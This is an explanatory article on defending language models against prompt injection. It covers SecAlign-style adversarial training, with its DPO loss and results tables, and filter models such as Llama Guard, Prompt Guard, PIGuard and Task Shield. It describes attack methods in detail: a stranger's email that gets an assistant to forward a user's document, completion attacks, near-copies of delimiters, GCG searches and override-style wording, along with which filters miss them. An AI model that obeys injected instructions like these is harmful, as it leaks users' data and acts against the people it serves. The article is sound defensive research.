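# Defending language models against prompt injection by adversarial training and by a second model used as a filter

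## What prompt injection is and what these defences change

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, a program that continues text. Companies now use these models to read mail, browse the web and operate other programs on someone's behalf. The attacker places instructions in text that the model processes, and the model follows them although neither its user nor its operator asked it to. The term dates from 2022. In the form that causes most concern today, the attacker puts the instructions in a web page, a CV or an email and waits for someone's assistant to read it, without ever using the system directly.

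Suppose a user asks an assistant with access to their mailbox to summarize the day's mail. Eleven of the twelve emails are ordinary. The twelfth, from a stranger, asks the assistant to forward a document from the user's files to an outside address. The assistant has a tool for sending email, because users want that too. A hijacked assistant sends the document, while a sound one delivers the summary and perhaps mentions that one email asks for a document.

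Besides wording the assistant's instructions carefully, developers can prevent this in two ways. They can train the model on mailboxes like this one until it ignores the stranger's request, or they can use a second model to inspect the first model's inputs or outputs.

### One sequence of tokens

Before the model runs, the application assembles its input from the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request, and the emails, which a tool returns. These begin as separate messages with labelled roles. A library function then joins them into one string, with special markers where one role ends and the next begins, as Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) describe in *SecPO*. Software splits the string into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Instructions and data go through the same mapping, as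 *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) points out, so both are in the same vector space. The model uses the whole sequence to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, appends it to the sequence, and repeats the process.

No step in this procedure separates instructions from data. The user's request and the stranger's request go through the same arithmetic. Only the markers and the surrounding text distinguish them, together with how much weight the model has learned in training to give to each.

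Older software had a similar weakness, SQL injection, which developers have largely eliminated. An attacker types a database command into a web form, and the database runs it. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the input to the database separately from the query, so the database never interprets it as an instruction. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in December 2025 in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that language models can't be fixed in the same way, because internally "there is only ever 'next token'".

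The confusion can occur without an attacker. In *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024) set up an email client on Microsoft's Phi-3-medium and instructed the model to summarise emails and never to act on requests inside them. When an email from a colleague planning a team event asked for a confirmation by reply, the model issued the command to send one.

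They also built a dataset to measure the problem. Each of its 9,160 items pairs an ordinary task with an unrelated question whose answer is easy to detect in the output. In one item, the task is to judge the sentiment of a sentence about a product launch, and the question asks what a group of crows is called. The researchers run every item twice, once with the question among the instructions and once with it in the data. If the word "murder" appears when the question is in the data, the model has answered a question it should only have analysed. Among the items where the expected word appears when the question is an instruction, the separation score is the share where it does not appear when the question is data. A model that ignored the boundary between instructions and data would score near zero. No model they tested scored high. Those models are long superseded, but the test still shows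 clearly what separation would mean, because it involves no malice and no harmful request.

Role markers should determine which instructions a model follows, and attackers cannot easily forge them if, as Chen and colleagues reasonably assume, a well-written library keeps all text inside the message it arrived in. Even so, *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) rates role markers as useful engineering practice but not a hard security boundary.

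Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, looked for the reason in models' activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes on the way to the next token. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different role markers and trained a simple classifier to recover the role from the activations. Because the text was the same each time, the classifier could learn only the effect of the markers. They then applied it to a short conversation about gardening, using the open model gpt-oss-20b. The classifier gave passages written as the model's private reasoning an average probability of 85% of being reasoning. The figure was 83% with all markers removed and 85% with the entire conversation marked as the user's words, so the style of the text affected the classification more than the markers did.

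Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, attacks succeeded about 2% of the time where the classifier showed the least confusion over roles and 70% of the time where it showed the most. This is a correlation, but the same paper has evidence closer to causal from a different attack, which imitates a model's reasoning. When the researchers reworded that attack to keep the argument but drop the imitated style, its success rate fell from 61% to 10%. If the researchers are right, the stranger's email is dangerous largely to the extent that it sounds like something the user would have typed.

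### Injection and jailbreaking

*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the idea of indirect prompt injection, in which the instructions arrive through third-party content and the user is not the attacker. Until then, researchers had mostly considered direct injection, in which the user's own input overrides the developer's system prompt. The delivery routes listed in the paper include web pages that a search will retrieve, emails sent to an assistant, and text that a user copies from a website and pastes without checking it.

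Jailbreaking is an attempt to make a model produce what its developer trained it to refuse. People often use "jailbreaking" and "prompt injection" interchangeably, to which Willison (2024), the programmer who popularised the latter term, objected. Under his definitions, which *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, injection requires an application that joins untrusted text to a trusted prompt, whereas jailbreaking targets the safety filters built into the model. The distinction is clear for indirect injection, because the attacker and the user are different people, but less clear for direct injection. Ye and colleagues count a jailbreak as a direct injection if the user's text impersonates a more privileged role.

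Refusing is enough against a jailbreak but not against an injection, as *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains. In a jailbreak the user's request is harmful, so a model that declines has done all it should. The mailbox user's request is legitimate. If the assistant stops work when it sees the stranger's email, the document stays where it is, but the user gets no summary, and anyone who can send an email can stop the assistant from working. The assistant has to ignore the planted instruction and still use the text around it, including the rest of that email if it holds something the user needs.

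Training a model to reject harmful requests does not solve this either, as Zverev and colleagues note, because what matters here is where an instruction comes from. An everyday request, such as forwarding a document, becomes an attack only because a stranger made it.

### What the attacker and the defender can reach

A security claim depends on a threat model, which states what the attacker knows and can do. Chen et al. and He et al. both assume that the attacker controls some of the untrusted data, in this case one email, but cannot alter the system prompt, the user's request or the model's weights (the numbers set in training that determine its output). Both otherwise assume a strong attacker. He et al. let the attacker know which defence is in place, query the finished agent repeatedly and watch what it does. Chen et al. let the attacker know the user's prompt and the harmless data around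 the injection, which a stranger writing to an unknown mailbox would rarely know.

Chen and colleagues assume that the system already knows which part of its input is trusted prompt and which is untrusted data. This assumption favours the defender. They also exclude cases where the agent should follow instructions in the data because they agree with what the user wants, such as when a user tells the assistant to do whatever Anna's email asks. People do make such requests, so a model that does well on the defined problem may still face harder ones in use.

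During training, the developer plants the injections and so knows where each one is. After release, the assistant receives a mailbox with no indication of whether it contains an attack.

The term "white-box" has two senses here, and confusing them leads to misread results. A defence is white-box if the defender can read or change the model's weights or internal states. Yi, Kiciman and colleagues (2023) separate white-box from black-box defences this way in *Benchmarking and Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models*. For attacks, the term describes what the attacker knows, and a presentation by Vassilev for the US standards institute NIST uses this to sort attacks into white-, grey- and black-box. An attacker who has the weights can calculate which changes to the email would make the model more likely to comply, which is called following the gradient, while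 an attacker without them has to try wordings and watch the results. A company that trains its own closed model therefore has a white-box defence and faces black-box attackers, until it publishes the weights and gives attackers the same access it has.

Neither recent paper focuses its tests on gradient attacks. Chen and colleagues argue that these attacks produce unreadable strings that a simple classifier can catch, though they report some white-box results separately. He and colleagues point out that an agent alternates between writing text and calling tools, and that gradients do not pass through tool calls.

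A filter model fits the label "white-box defence" only loosely, because it can guard a model without access to that model's weights. Both adversarial training and filtering require the defender to work with models, either by changing the original or by adding a second one, whereas a prompt-based defence changes only text.

### Where a defence acts

In adversarial training, the developer trains the assistant's own model on inputs with injected instructions until it ignores them. Filtering adds a second model that screens emails before the assistant processes them, or screens the assistant's replies and actions before they take effect. Prompt wording changes the prompt but not the models, either marking the untrusted text, for instance by enclosing each email in tags, or warning against it. Tool restrictions, the approach that David C stresses most, limit the damage if an email hijacks the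 model, for instance by withholding the sending tool while the assistant handles mail from strangers.

This training is usually fine-tuning, which continues training a finished model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In its simplest form, each example pairs an input with a desired output, and the training program shifts the model's weights slightly to make that output more probable, repeating this over thousands of examples. To defend against injection, the developer takes an ordinary request with its data and inserts a foreign instruction into the data. The desired output is the answer the undefended model gives when that instruction is absent.

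Chen and colleagues define the ideal result by the probabilities of the model's possible outputs. These should be the same on an input with an injection as if the injection had been removed, and the same on a clean input as in the undefended model. A filter doesn't change the assistant's weights, so the assistant is still as easy to hijack as before with any attack the filter misses.

### Measuring attacks, work and false alarms

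Much of the evidence on both defences comes from AgentDojo, a test environment by Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024). In it, agents use simulated office, team-chat, travel and banking tools on data with planted injections. AgentDojo began with 97 user tasks and 629 attack cases, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) counts over 900 combinations of a user's task with an attacker's. After each run, fixed code checks what happened in the simulated accounts, such as whether an email went out, so the result does not depend on another language model that the injection might also hijack.

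The usual measures are easiest to explain with the mailbox example, using invented numbers. Suppose the assistant runs on 200 clean mailboxes and 100 that contain the stranger's email, while a filter records a verdict on each mailbox without blocking anything.

| Mailbox | Runs | Summary delivered | Document forwarded | Both | Filter raises a flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 200 | 180 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
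| With injection | 100 | 70 | 20 | 12 | 85 |

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacked runs in which the model carries out the attacker's task. If it does so in 20 of 100 runs, the ASR is 20%. Benign utility is the share of the user's tasks the model completes when there is no attack. If it completes 180 of 200, benign utility is 90%. Utility under attack is the share of the user's tasks it completes when the data contains an injection. If it completes 70 of 100, utility under attack is 70%.

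That 70% includes 12 runs in which the assistant both delivered the summary and forwarded the document. He and colleagues would count those runs as completed. Debenedetti and colleagues would report 58%, because their definition also requires that the attack leave no side effects. Anyone comparing utility figures across papers has to check which definition each paper uses.

A low ASR can also mislead. An assistant that refuses everything scores 0% but is useless, which is visible in the two utility figures. Debenedetti and colleagues found that weak models in 2024 often failed at the attacker's task even after the injection had hijacked them, so they looked safer than they were.

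Two further rates describe the filter. Its true positive rate is the share of attacked inputs that it flags, which is 85 of 100, or 85%. Its false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags, which is 6 of 200, or 3%. Neither rate measures how often the document is forwarded. Suppose the filter stops every run that it flags. It missed 15 attacked mailboxes, and the table does not show how many of those runs would have ended in a forwarded document, so the ASR could be anywhere from 0% to 15%. Benign utility would be between 87% and 90%, depending on how many of the six wrongly flagged runs would have succeeded. Utility under attack would fall to at most 15%, because only the 15 users whose mailboxes the filter missed could still receive a summary. A filter that removed only the offending email and passed on the other eleven could avoid much of that loss.

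All these figures are for one attempt per case. ASR@k is the share of cases in which at least one of k attempts succeeds, and it rises quickly with k. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. An adaptive attacker, who revises the email after each failure, may need far fewer attempts.

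## Training a model to ignore instructions in data

To train an assistant to ignore instructions in the stranger's email, a developer first puts untrusted data in its own part of the input, marked by a message role or by reserved tokens. Software strips those tokens from the data, because otherwise the stranger could type them and fake the end of the email. The developer then fine-tunes the model on examples with instructions planted in the marked part, so that it learns not to follow them.

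### Two early versions

Yi and colleagues tried this in 2023 as part of BIPIA, their benchmark for indirect prompt injection. They put special tokens around the external content and fine-tuned the model on examples containing attacks. In *StruQ*, Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024) used the original code to reproduce the defence on Vicuna-7B, a small open chat model. On BIPIA's test set of emails, tables and web questions, the defence reduced the success rate of the strongest attack they tried from 99.5% to 7%.

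The protection didn't carry over to other material. On Chen and colleagues' test set, an attack that tells the model to disregard its earlier instructions still worked 54% of the time, down from 67%, and a gradient attack worked every time. The training also damaged the model's ordinary answers. A judge model preferred them to a reference model's answers 54% of the time before training and 26% of the time afterwards.

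Chen and colleagues suspected several causes. The injected instructions in BIPIA's training set came from a different source than the legitimate ones, so the model could learn to ignore instructions of a certain kind rather than instructions in a certain part of the input. The training set contained no clean examples. The vectors for the new tokens started out random, and the data could contain imitations of those tokens. StruQ differs from BIPIA on all of these points, so comparing them can't show which one mattered most.

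In 2024 Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the instruction hierarchy, which ranks the system message above the user's message and the user's message above the output of tools. When two instructions conflict, the model should follow the higher-ranked one. OpenAI used this training in GPT-4o mini but did not release an implementation, so outside researchers could only query the finished model. In *SecAlign*, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) measured an attack success rate of 1% on it. This is weak evidence of robustness, because they could run only the weakest attack in their collection. The gradient attack needs the model's weights, and the other hand-written attacks need its delimiters, which OpenAI had not published.

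### A boundary the data cannot forge

StruQ, short for "structured queries", was the first in a line of methods from overlapping teams led by Sizhe Chen. SecAlign, Meta-SecAlign and SecPO followed. Like parameterised queries in SQL, StruQ keeps prompt and data apart until a program called the front end assembles them.

The front end starts from a common text format that introduces each part of the input with hash marks, a word such as "instruction" or "input", and a colon. Anyone can type those characters into an email, so Chen and colleagues replaced them with five reserved tokens, which stand for the hash marks, the colon and the words "instruction", "input" and "response". Only a few exact strings turn into these tokens, and the front end deletes those strings from the data, along with any pair of hash marks. It repeats the deletion until nothing is left to delete, because removing one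 string can join the text on either side into another.

The filter targets completion attacks, in which the attacker forges an answer to the user's request and adds a new request, so that the model treats the first one as finished. With the genuine delimiters, these attacks worked 96% of the time against both undefended models in the study. An attacker who knows about the filter can try near-copies of the delimiters, with a typo or a missing colon. Most of these worked about 90% of the time against the undefended models but at most 1% against StruQ, because the near-copies become ordinary tokens and the model was trained to rely on the reserved ones.

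A model has no learned vector for a new token, and fine-tuning alone was too short to teach it a useful one from scratch. Chen and colleagues therefore started each reserved token with the vector of the ordinary token it replaced, then let training adjust it.

### StruQ: rewarding the right answer

StruQ starts with a base model, which can continue text but has not yet learned to follow instructions. It then changes the training that would normally teach the model to follow them. StruQ builds its training set from a public collection of tasks, each with an instruction, usually some data, and a good response.

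Suppose one task asks for a summary of an email and another asks for words that rhyme with "moon". The developer builds an attacked example by appending the second request to the email and keeping the summary as the desired response. Chen and colleagues assigned a quarter of the tasks to this simple attack. They assigned another quarter to an imitation of completion attacks, which puts a forged response and made-up delimiters before the injected request, and left the remaining half unchanged. Tasks without data also stayed unchanged, even if assigned an attack, because they had no place to insert one. The forged response had to differ from the correct one, because otherwise the model learned to copy its answer from the input.

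Both requests come from the same collection, so only the rhyme request's position marks it as an attack. This was the intended improvement over BIPIA. It also means nobody has to write malicious instructions for the training set.

The training is ordinary supervised fine-tuning. For an attacked input x and a desired response y_w, the loss is −log p(y_w | x), where p(y_w | x) is the probability that the model gives to that response. The loss is zero when the model is certain to produce the response and grows as the response becomes less likely.

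Chen and colleagues trained Llama-7B and Mistral-7B in this way and tested them on 208 AlpacaFarm tasks, with an injected instruction to print a fixed word. No hand-written attack succeeded more than 2% of the time. On AlpacaEval, the judge-model comparison in which BIPIA's damage had appeared, Llama's win rate rose from 67.2% to 67.6% and Mistral's fell from 80.0% to 78.7%.

Attacks that search for an effective wording succeeded much more often. In one, a second language model proposes injections and revises them over about 100 queries. StruQ cut this attack's success rate from 97% to 9% on Llama-7B, but only from 100% to 36% on Mistral-7B. The greedy coordinate gradient attack (GCG) uses the model's weights to search for a string of tokens to add after the injection, and may query the model 256,000 times for a single task. Against StruQ, GCG still succeeded 58% of the time on Llama-7B and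 56% on Mistral-7B, down from 97% and 99%.

Chen and colleagues attributed this to the search fitting each injection to the user's request. The hand-written attacks used the same text for every task, much as the training examples did. Of the injections that the second language model wrote against StruQ, 68% were closely related in meaning to the original instruction. In the mailbox example, such an injection would present forwarding the document as part of summarising the mail.

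### SecAlign: penalising the wrong answer

StruQ trains the model on desired answers but not on hijacked ones. For a classifier with two labels, this would hardly matter, because raising the probability of one label lowers the probability of the other. But a language model with a vocabulary of V tokens has V^L possible outputs of length L, so making the desired answer more likely doesn't necessarily make the attacker's answer less likely. Chen and colleagues argued that this explained StruQ's weakness, and in SecAlign they trained on both kinds of answer.

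The technique comes from preference training, which developers use to make models more helpful or polite. Normally people have to judge which of two responses they prefer, but here the developer already knows which one to prefer. In one of the paper's examples, the instruction asks for a Python function, and the data describes the function's task, which is to test whether a number is prime, but ends with an injected question about whether dinosaurs exist. The preferred response is the function, and the rejected one is a reply about dinosaurs. Both come from the public collection, where each is the stored response to one of the two tasks the developer joined. In about 90% of the examples the injected request just follows the data, and the rest imitate completion attacks.

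An obvious loss for such pairs would be log p(y_l | x) − log p(y_w | x), where y_l is the rejected answer. It has no floor, however. Training could lower it forever by making the rejected answer ever less likely, whatever that did to the rest of the model's output, and earlier work had found that this loss tends to produce incoherent text. SecAlign uses direct preference optimisation (DPO) instead:

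$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,r(y_w) - r(y_l)\,]\big), \qquad r(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The symbols mean the following:

- x is the whole input, including the injection.
- y_w is the preferred, secure answer, and y_l is the rejected answer, which obeys the injection.
- π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives to the whole answer y, found by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. θ stands for the weights that training changes.
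- π_ref(y | x) is the same probability under a frozen copy of the model from before this training.
- r(y) is the log-ratio, which compares these two probabilities for an answer y.
- β is a positive constant that sets how much a given change in probability counts. SecAlign uses 0.1.
- σ is the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
- log is the natural logarithm.

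The log-ratio is positive if training has made the answer more likely and negative if training has made it less likely. The argument of σ, β[r(y_w) − r(y_l)], is the margin. It measures how far training has moved the model towards the secure answer relative to the insecure one.

Before the first training step, the model and its frozen copy are identical, so both log-ratios and the margin are 0. Since σ(0) = 0.5, the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.693.

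Suppose that after some training the log-ratio is +5 for the secure answer and −15 for the insecure one. The secure answer has become e⁵, or about 148, times as likely as before, and the insecure one about 3.3 million times less likely. These factors are so large because they apply to whole answers, where small changes at each token multiply. The margin is 0.1 × 5 − 0.1 × (−15) = 2. Since σ(2) is about 0.881, the loss has fallen to −log 0.881, or 0.127.

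The loss flattens out as the margin m grows. Its slope with respect to m is −σ(−m), which has a size of 0.5 at the start and about 0.12 at a margin of 2. A pair that the model already handles well therefore affects the weights only about a quarter as much as a new one. This flattening and the comparison with the frozen copy make runaway changes less likely than they are with the simpler loss.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. Log-ratios of −5 and −25 would also give a margin of 2, but the secure answer would then be less likely than before training. Chen and colleagues did not see this drop in their experiments with Llama-7B, where SecAlign lowered the average log-probability of the insecure answers to about −300, compared with −140 for StruQ, without affecting that of the secure answers. SecPO, the team's 2026 method, changes the loss.

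### SecAlign's results and why they moved

Chen and colleagues again added an instruction to the 208 AlpacaFarm tasks telling the model to print a fixed word, and counted an attack as successful if the response began with that word. The table gives success rates for the strongest hand-written attack and the strongest of three automated searches, one of which was GCG. The makers of the models labelled "Instruct" had already trained them to follow instructions.

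| Model | Hand-written: undefended | StruQ | SecAlign | Searched: undefended | StruQ | SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 59% | 2% | 0% | 89% | 34% | 1% |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 51% | 0% | 0% | 98% | 62% | 1% |
| Llama-7B | 75% | 0.5% | 0% | 97% | 60% | 14% |
| Mistral-7B | 89% | 4% | 0% | 95% | 41% | 1% |
| Llama3-8B | 90% | 0% | 0% | 98% | 43% | 9% |

The improvement over StruQ against attacks found by search is large on every model. AlpacaEval win rates stayed within about a percentage point of the undefended models' rates or rose slightly, but scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell by 3.2 points for Mistral-7B and 2.2 points for Llama3-8B.

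The SecAlign paper reports that the gradient attack succeeds 41% of the time against StruQ on Mistral-7B, while the StruQ paper reports 56%. Different scoring may explain part of the gap, since the StruQ team read the responses to decide whether the model had obeyed, while the SecAlign team required the response to begin with the word the attacker requested. Scoring can't explain all of it, because the figure for Llama-7B rose from 58% in the StruQ paper to 60% in the SecAlign paper.

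SecAlign's headline success rate for the strongest attack changed from about 0% to 8% between versions of the paper, for unclear reasons. The earlier figure described Llama3-8B-Instruct and didn't hold for every model, since the table lists 14% for Llama-7B under the same set of attacks. Later tests refuted the more optimistic reading.

### Meta-SecAlign: a shortcut and its repair

SecAlign's damage to agents became visible only on a larger model and on tasks with tools. *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) applied the SecAlign recipe to Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and tested the result on AgentDojo. Benign utility fell from 59.8% to 6.2%. The attack success rate was 0%, but that means little when the model fails most tasks even without an attack.

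They traced much of the failure to the position of the planted instructions, which SecAlign always put at the end of the data. A model can satisfy that training by ignoring the last instruction in the last message, wherever it comes from. In AgentDojo, however, a system message full of standing instructions comes first and the user's request comes last. When the user asked an agent trained this way to read a landlord's notice and adjust a rent payment, the agent returned an empty response.

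Meta-SecAlign keeps the DPO loss but changes the training examples. The input has a separate role for untrusted data, in addition to the usual system and user roles. In 45% of the examples the injected request comes after the data, in 45% it comes before, and 10% imitate completion attacks, which have to come at the end. Because the injection can be at either end, the model can't identify it by position and has to rely on the role.

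The second change is that in Meta-SecAlign the undefended model writes both answers itself, whereas SecAlign used stored responses from text-davinci-003, an old OpenAI model. For the preferred answer, the model receives the legitimate instruction with clean data. For example, if the instruction is to give a recipe for a named dish and the data is "omelette", it writes an omelette recipe. For the rejected answer, it receives only the injected request, such as a question about the origins of yoga. The model never has to resist an attack while writing these answers, so it doesn't need to be secure to begin with.

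Chen and colleagues reasoned that training on answers in another model's style teaches the model something besides security. Their comparison on the 70B model separates the effects of the two changes. The last column uses Zverev and colleagues' dataset of unrelated questions and counts a case as a failure if any of six attack techniques gets the model to answer the question.

| Answers written by | Position of injection | AgentDojo benign utility | AgentDojo ASR | Unrelated question answered |
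|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defensive training | – | 59.8% | 14.7% | 99.7% |
| The model itself | End | 15.5% | 0% | 4.0% |
| The model itself | Start or end | 84.5% | 1.9% | 4.0% |
| text-davinci-003 | Start or end | 15.5% | 0% | 3.4% |
| GPT-5 | Start or end | 57.7% | 7.7% | 36.2% |

Neither change is enough by itself. GPT-5 is a far stronger model than Llama-3.3-70B, but training on its answers produced a less secure model, which supports the argument about style.

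The 84.5% should be read with caution, because a defence shouldn't make an agent 25 points better at its ordinary work, and on other models this one didn't. Llama-3.3-70B tended to produce tool calls that could not run, or to start the same calls over and over, and the training stopped this for reasons that Chen and colleagues could not determine. The results on Qwen3.6-27B, a 2026 model, probably show the recipe's effect more fairly. Its AgentDojo utility went from 89.7% to 87.6%, while the attack success rate fell from 26.7% to 2.2%.

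The training data consists of about 19,000 preference pairs built from general instructions with planted requests, and it contains no agent tasks. Training the 70B model took seven hours on eight high-end GPUs. The learned behaviour still carried over to tool use. On InjecAgent, a benchmark in which a tool's output contains instructions to call a harmful tool, the 70B model's attack success rate fell from 53.8% to 0.5%. In the tests of the 70B model on InjecAgent and AgentDojo, the researchers added a second protection by repeating the user's request after the tool output, for both the undefended and defended models. They report that results without this reminder support the same conclusion.

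SecAlign and Meta-SecAlign train only a small addition to the model, using a method called LoRA. For a weight matrix W, the defended model uses W + (α/r)BA, where B and A are two thin trained matrices, r is their shared inner dimension, and α is a constant that whoever deploys the model can adjust without retraining. Setting α to zero restores the undefended model, and intermediate values give partial protection. On the 70B model, raising α steadily lowered the average attack success rate and reduced average utility only slightly. The defence adds no computation when the model runs.

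Training a model to ignore commands in data could also make it overlook them when the user wants it to work with them, such as when translating an email that consists mostly of requests. The SecAlign paper listed this as a possible weakness. Chen and colleagues tested it by asking the 70B model to rephrase commands without carrying them out. Meta-SecAlign did better than the undefended model, rephrasing correctly 78.9% of the time compared with 19.8%. But rephrasing a command is simpler than deciding which requests in an email the user would want the assistant to act on, and the training is not designed to teach that decision.

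The gradient attack remained hard to defend against. In the new tests it succeeded 53.8% of the time against SecAlign on Llama-3.3-70B and 28.8% on Llama-3.1-8B, whereas SecAlign's original paper reports 0% for GCG on Llama3-8B-Instruct. The models and input format had changed, so the tests don't exactly repeat the original, but the results greatly weaken the claim that preference training had nearly solved the problem. The attack succeeded somewhat less often against Meta-SecAlign, at 47.1% and 20.7% respectively. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks that adapt to the defence have since defeated Meta-SecAlign too.

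## Using a second model as a filter: what it is asked to judge

A filter can be a separate model or a second call to the assistant's own model. It can screen incoming emails, finished replies, or each tool call before the software carries it out.

The question a developer sets for a filter and the information the filter receives determine what it can catch. A filter that receives only a stranger's email has no information about the user's request for a summary. Developers have tried four questions: whether a text is harmful, whether it contains an instruction that doesn't belong there, whether an action serves the user's request, and whether a text changes a model's behaviour on a test task.

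### Is the text harmful?

Harm filters come from research on jailbreaking, where the aim is to block answers that the model should have refused to give. Phute, Helbling and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Self Defense*, built one that needs no training. Their software inserts a finished answer into a fixed question about whether the text contains harmful content, and a language model replies yes or no. This judge can be another instance of the model that wrote the answer. It receives the answer without the user's prompt, so an attack in the prompt reaches the judge only if the answer repeats it.

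The layout of the judge's prompt strongly affected how often it flagged harmless answers. When the question came before the text, Llama 2, an open model from 2023, flagged 42% of its own harmless answers, including one about how to open a spreadsheet. When the question came after the text, it flagged 9%.

Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, trained a model specifically to act as a filter. Security testers at Meta labelled 13,997 prompts and responses, and the researchers fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on three quarters of them. Llama Guard receives a list of forbidden categories with descriptions, a conversation, and an instruction to judge either the user's messages or the assistant's. The same model can therefore check prompts before the assistant receives them and responses after the assistant writes them. It outputs "safe" or "unsafe", followed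 by any violated categories, and the probability of that first word serves as a score.

Developers can edit the list of categories. To make the model use the list it is given instead of memorising one, Inan and colleagues sometimes removed the violated category from the list in a training example and changed the label to "safe".

The original list has six categories: violence and hate, sexual content, illegal weapons, controlled substances, suicide and self-harm, and criminal planning. None of them covers the stranger's emailed request to forward a document, which is something colleagues ask of each other every day. Phute and colleagues' filter would also miss the attack. It would receive the assistant's final reply, an accurate summary of the day's mail, after the assistant had already sent the document, and would find nothing harmful in it.

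Making a harm filter stricter doesn't help it distinguish a user's instruction from the same instruction injected by an attacker. "Please forward the contract to this address" is legitimate when the user types it and an attack when it appears in a stranger's email. A filter that receives only those words has to treat both cases alike, because the only difference is who wrote them. A developer could add a category to Llama Guard for requests that don't come from the user, but its input has only user and assistant turns, with no separate role for the text of an email. Harm filters are still useful against injections with a harmful goal, such as making the assistant write abuse.

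### Does the text contain an instruction that does not belong there?

An injection detector usually checks input before it reaches the assistant. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) describes the standard arrangement, in which the detector receives one string, returns a score or a yes-or-no verdict, and blocks whatever it flags. It keeps no memory of earlier inputs and never receives the assistant's output.

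Prompt Guard 2 is a detector of this type. It is part of *LlamaFirewall*, Meta's open-source set of security tools for agents (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025). It is a fine-tuned version of DeBERTa, a small language model that labels text instead of continuing it. The two versions have 86 million and 22 million parameters, compared with billions in a typical chat model, so it is practical to scan every user message and every tool output. The training data includes harmless web text, ordinary prompts, known attacks, synthetic attacks, and attacks that testers had found against earlier versions.

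The first Prompt Guard was meant to detect any text that would redirect the assistant to a different goal. It raised too many false alarms, which Chennabasappa and colleagues attribute to its lack of information about what the user wanted or what the application was for. They narrowed the second version to explicit jailbreak techniques, such as telling the model to disregard its instructions, assigning it an unrestricted role, or imitating the special formatting of its input. These techniques tend to use repetitive wording, which a small classifier can learn to recognise.

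Asking the filter a narrower question causes fewer false alarms, but the question then doesn't cover the simplest form of the mailbox attack, in which a stranger emails a polite request for the document. Prompt Guard 2 probably has nothing to detect in such an email, though it would if the stranger demanded that the assistant abandon its instructions.

Reliance on wording can also make a detector flag harmless text. Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, tested a DeBERTa detector that the security company ProtectAI had released without its training data. The detector labelled a programmer's question about whether to ignore a warning in some code as an injection. Its attention weights, which indicate how strongly each word feeds into the computation, were far higher for "ignore" than for the rest of the sentence.

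Li and Liu's own detector, now known as PIGuard, also uses DeBERTa. They gathered 61,089 harmless texts and 15,666 injections, mostly from 20 public datasets. Because some formats were rare in those datasets, they had GPT-4o-mini write extra injections in 17 formats, including emails, tables and web pages.

After the first round of training, Li and Liu fed the detector every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an injection, so any token the detector flagged revealed a shortcut it had learned. They then had GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless sentences containing one to three of these tokens, and added the sentences to the training data. This procedure finds the words the detector is biased against, so nobody has to guess them in advance.

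However, it can't supply the missing context. PIGuard might flag the stranger's email because it resembles the injected emails in its training data. But an email in which Anna asks the user to send her slides by Friday also contains a request for a document. Telling the two apart requires knowing whom each request addresses, what the user asked the assistant to do, and perhaps who Anna is. The string contains some of this at best, and doesn't contain the user's request.

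### Does the action serve the user's request?

The filter in *The Task Shield* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2024) compares each instruction with the user's goals. It uses a prompted language model, so it needs no training. In the experiments, this was the same model that ran the assistant.

For every message in the conversation, this model first lists the instructions it contains, including implicit ones and ones nested inside others. Instructions from the user go on a list of tasks, T_u. Every instruction from elsewhere, whether a step in the assistant's plan, a tool call or a line in an email, gets a score from 0 to 1 for how much it contributes to each of those tasks. Task Shield adds up the scores:

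$$s(e) = \sum_{t \in T_u} c(e,t)$$

Task Shield scores how much an instruction contributes to each of the user's tasks, and treats the instruction as misaligned only if every score is 0. If the user wants a dentist's appointment, an instruction to look up the dentist's phone number doesn't make the appointment, but it helps, so it gets a positive score and passes. An attacker could exploit this leniency by making an instruction look slightly useful.

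Task Shield handles a misaligned instruction differently depending on where it appears. If the instruction is in a tool's output, Task Shield passes the whole output to the assistant with a warning that identifies the instruction and reminds the assistant of the user's tasks. If it is in the assistant's own message, Task Shield gives the assistant feedback, and the assistant may revise the message, over several rounds if necessary. Task Shield also blocks misaligned tool calls.

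In the mailbox example, T_u contains one task, summarising the day's mail. Forwarding a document does not contribute to that task, so the assistant receives all twelve emails with a warning about one of them. It can still write the summary. If it tries to send the document anyway, Task Shield blocks the call without having to decide whether forwarding documents is harmful.

AlignmentCheck, another part of LlamaFirewall, checks only the assistant's behaviour. Each time the assistant chooses an action, a large prompted model receives the user's goal, a record of the earlier steps, and the chosen action with the assistant's stated reasoning. It writes a short analysis, then answers "true" if the assistant is pursuing an unintended goal and "false" if not. The prompt tells it to give the assistant the benefit of the doubt. An unrelated action with no effect, such as waiting, doesn't count as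 misaligned.

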